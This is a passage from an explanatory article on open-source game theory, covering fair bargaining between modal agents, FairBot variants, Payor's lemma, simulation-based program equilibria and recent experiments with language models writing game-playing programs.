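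Both players get less than the 2.5 that an even mixture of the two good outcomes would give them. But this loss means that neither player gains by demanding more. If X had considered (2.5, 2.5) fair, the result would have been (2, 2.5), which is better for Y and no worse for X. Yudkowsky suggested tilting the limits slightly, so that a player who makes a more extreme demand gets a little less.

To turn the rule into modal agents, we need an ordered list of deals that both programs know, with the better deals first. Benja Fallenstein suggested that each program look in PA+N for a proof that the other chooses the Nth deal, skipping any deal it does not accept itself. Let deal 1 be (3, 2), deal 2 be (2, 3) and deal 3 be (2, 2), and suppose that a deal takes effect only if both programs choose it. X chooses deal 1 if PA+1 proves that Y does. Otherwise, X chooses deal 3 if PA+3 proves that Y does.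 Y does the same for deals 2 and 3, using PA+2 and PA+3.

| World | X chooses | Y chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | deal 1 | deal 2 |
| 1 | deal 1 | deal 2 |
| 2 | deal 3 | deal 2 |
| 3 | deal 3 | deal 3 |
| 4 | deal 3 | deal 3 |

The programs agree on deal 3 from world 3 on, so each player gets 2. This agreement depends on the proof systems increasing in strength. If both programs used PA for every search, X would choose deal 1 and Y deal 2 at world 0, and neither would choose any deal at higher worlds, so both players would get 0. To prove that X reaches deal 3, PA would have to prove that X's first search fails, and so prove its own consistency.

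The order of the list causes trouble when the players are too generous. Suppose X considers (2, 3) fair and Y considers (3, 2) fair. Both players then accept either deal, and they get whichever comes first on the list. Each player therefore has a reason to submit a program that puts its own favourite first. If both do so and put (2, 2) third, their searches for the two better deals fail and they settle for (2, 2).

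One remedy is for each agent to accept only outcomes that give neither player more than its fair point does. This leaves a single best acceptable outcome, and the order no longer matters, but the players lose everything they were both willing to give away. If two people each offer the other a whole dollar, this rule leaves them both with nothing. Another proposal replaces the list of deals with a list of values for the product of the two payoffs. Players who are too generous then get the largest feasible multiple of what they asked for, which in this example is about 2.5 each. But both programs still need the same list of values, which requires some agreement before the game.

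### Three or more players

The fairness rule also works for larger groups. Each player accepts an outcome if it thinks no other player gets more than a fair share. Suppose three players divide 12 units, and each thinks it should get 6 and the others 3 each. Each then gets 3, the most the other two will allow, and 3 units go to waste. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the rule to any number of players who may choose their actions at random, and gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

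In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the members of a group cooperate once they verify that the group is trustworthy. They do not need to bargain, because the only outcome for them to agree on is that everyone cooperates.

In games of pure conflict, letting players choose conditional programs can remove an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players toss a coin and each wins half the time. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that the game has no equilibrium when the players choose modal agents instead, even if they choose them at random. Whatever probabilities one player assigns to the agents, the other has replies that win with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

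The proof depends on a lemma that for any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. A finite set is enough because some finite set always has nearly all of the probability. The lemma holds because each box in a modal agent's formula can change only once as we move up the worlds, from true to false, so the agent can change its reply only finitely many times. An opponent that makes a long enough series of predictions, each in a much stronger system than the last, can continue past the last of these changes. Choosing an agent by coin toss does not help, because the opponent reasons about the agent that the coin has selected.

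### Coin tosses and uncertain beliefs

A program could instead toss the coin while it runs, but then "X cooperates" no longer has a fixed truth value. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* solves this by giving the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. Once we fix the bits, the program is deterministic, so PA can prove facts about it case by case. For example, suppose a program cooperates with DefectBot if its first three bits are all 0 and otherwise defects. By going through the eight possible patterns, PA can prove that the program defects with probability 7/8.

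Uncertainty about the opponent is harder to handle. Oesterheld asks in the interview which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan replies that the proofs seem to stand for the players' good beliefs about each other, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem still holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld agrees, and adds that the mathematics therefore differs somewhat from how real agents would reason.

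The obvious way to close this gap is to let □ₚA mean that the agent assigns A a probability of at least p, but this breaks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which applies Distribution to the agent's beliefs. Generalisation still holds if the agent gives every theorem probability 1, but Distribution fails. If A and A → B each have probability 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 can believe both premises but not the conclusion.

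Payor's lemma survives, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes. It states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof needs only two assumptions about □ₚ:

- If the system proves A, it proves □ₚA.
- If the system proves A → B, it proves □ₚA → □ₚB.

The second assumption is weaker than Distribution because it applies only when the implication is a theorem, not when it is merely probable. It is reasonable for probabilities, since B is at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Every line of the lemma's original proof still follows when these two assumptions replace Generalisation and Distribution.

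Let x be the statement that two agents both cooperate, and let □ₚx mean that both assign x a probability of at least p. Suppose each agent cooperates when it assigns a probability of at least p to the statement "if □ₚx, then x". The lemma's premise, □ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x, then holds, so the agents can use the lemma.

However, the system must prove the lemma's premise that both agents follow this rule, even though the agents may act on beliefs that are less than certain. The lemma does not apply if an agent is only 95% sure of its opponent's source code. It therefore shows how to put a threshold in the rule, but not how to cooperate with an opponent whose program is uncertain.

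### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids proofs altogether. The *ε-grounded FairBot* cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

Without its first line, this is the simulating program that never halts against a copy of itself. That line gives each run probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The probability that the chain continues beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. The last run in the chain returns C, and each run above it copies this answer. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though each cooperates unconditionally only with probability ε.

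The first line has the same effect as the box in a modal equation, because it guarantees a single solution. Let x and y be the probabilities that two programs cooperate. If each just copies the other, then x = y, which any probability satisfies. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the equations are

x = ε + (1 − ε)y

y = ε + (1 − ε)x

and for any ε above 0 the only solution is x = y = 1. There is also a solution if the opponent runs the ε-grounded FairBot and does the opposite. Then y = 1 − x, and x is 1/(2 − ε), or slightly more than one half. When two deterministic programs follow these rules without the first line, there is no solution at all.

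Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game in the same way.

The program pays a small price for its first line. Against DefectBot it gets 1 − ε on average, while DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, so the program is slightly exploitable. DefectBot still gets no more than the 2 points it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 1/2. (The 2022 compatibility note uses different payoffs, for which the limit is 2/3.)

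A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the program slower. A chain between two copies averages 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains go beyond 100. This takes far less computation than checking every string of up to k characters for a proof, but *A failed solution to open-source game theory* still treats long run times as a drawback of the program. If the opponent calculates for an hour before cooperating, simulating it also takes an hour, while a proof that it cooperates might not require the calculation.

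Proof search and simulation also place different requirements on the opponent. Proof search works only if the opponent's code is open to formal reasoning, which may rule out a large neural network. Simulation only requires running the opponent, but the opponent must halt and must be unable to tell the simulation from the real game. If it could tell, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. A FairBot with a limit on its proofs avoids both problems, because it halts against any opponent and its proofs are about what the opponent does in the real game.

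### Do the two kinds of FairBot cooperate?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that they do. Let c be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot", and let d be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random bits are". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □d → c, from the code of FairBot.
2. c → d, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
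3. □d → d, from lines 1 and 2.
4. d, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of d and cooperates. Only one of the two programs reasons about the other, but one box is enough to determine what both do, as in the earlier case of an agent reasoning about a world that ran it.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Here that implication follows directly from the code of the ε-grounded FairBot, so CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem.

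PrudentBot has to be changed because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The 2022 note instead requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the test succeeds and both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. With a suitable θ and ε, any two of the four programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. A player can therefore choose among quite different methods without coordinating with the opponent, though CliqueBot still defects against all four.

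### Simulating more than one opponent

The ε-grounded FairBot does not extend easily to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. This average is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations may never stop. The probability that they do stop is ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

A program could choose one opponent at random and simulate only that one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave them alone or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, each player gets 6 points.

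Suppose that player 2 defects. If player 1 takes 3 points from player 2 but player 3 keeps cooperating, player 2 still gets 8. Player 2's payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 defects as well, so it takes both of the other players to make defection unprofitable. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 doesn't know whom to punish, because it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for doing so.

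Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is its position in an imaginary repeated game.
2. If T is 0, it makes an opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, for each of the earlier positions from 0 to T − 1. It does this by removing numbers from the start of the sequence.
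4. It responds to the whole history of moves that these runs produce.

The programs all halt with probability 1, because every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it. Player 1 can now see who defected first.

If we follow these steps literally with n players, a program at position T causes (n + 1)ᵀ runs in total, counting its own. With three players and ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average, and a program at that position causes 262,144 runs. Many of these runs repeat the same calculation, so storing the results would save most of the computation.

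Moshe Tennenholtz had shown which payoffs programs can reach in equilibrium if they compare source code. The players must be able to produce these payoffs by choosing their actions independently, and each player must get at least the minimum it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared random numbers, their simulating programs can reach all payoffs that give every player strictly more than this minimum. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program of the general kind they define can always reach all of Tennenholtz's payoffs. Their own programs can still reach those that give every player more than the minimum if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The three-player game above meets this condition, so cooperation is possible there with or without shared random numbers. It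 is still an open question exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without them.

### Experiments with programs that read programs

In the interview, Filan describes a tournament for such programs. Contestants submitted short JavaScript programs, and any that ran too long were disqualified. Many entries searched the opponent's code for a certain string and cooperated if they found it. Filan thinks such tricks were better than nothing for players who could not write a cleverer program within the limits. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, whose winning program contained the words other programs were searching for, but defected.

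More recent experiments use language models to read the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents FairBot and Löb's theorem as part of the theory behind its method. It says that FairBot's derivation effectively establishes a result like Tennenholtz's for the same range of payoffs. This is too strong, because the derivation yields only mutual cooperation, and Tennenholtz's result depends on comparing source code.

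In the experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini model receives the source code of one agent and writes a program for the other. It then revises the program using error messages and the results of play, after which the two agents swap roles. The experiments involve no proofs, and the finished programs do not read each other when they run. Because each program is a reply to code that is already fixed, the circular dependence that Löb's theorem resolves never arises.

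Lin and colleagues tested the method on three small games in which both agents receive the same payoff, and on a task in which two agents must collect food together on a grid. The agents quickly found the best outcome in all three games, including one where each could lose 30 points through a mismatch. On the grid, some runs came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later steps. Lin and colleagues describe these results as not yet stable. The agents' interests coincide in all four tasks, so neither could gain by exploiting the other, the danger FairBot was designed to avoid.

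*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, which Lin and colleagues credit as the first to use language models in this way, also relies on the models' own reading of the code. It examines how well they play when each agent can see the other's program, and Lin and colleagues describe its main method as prompting.
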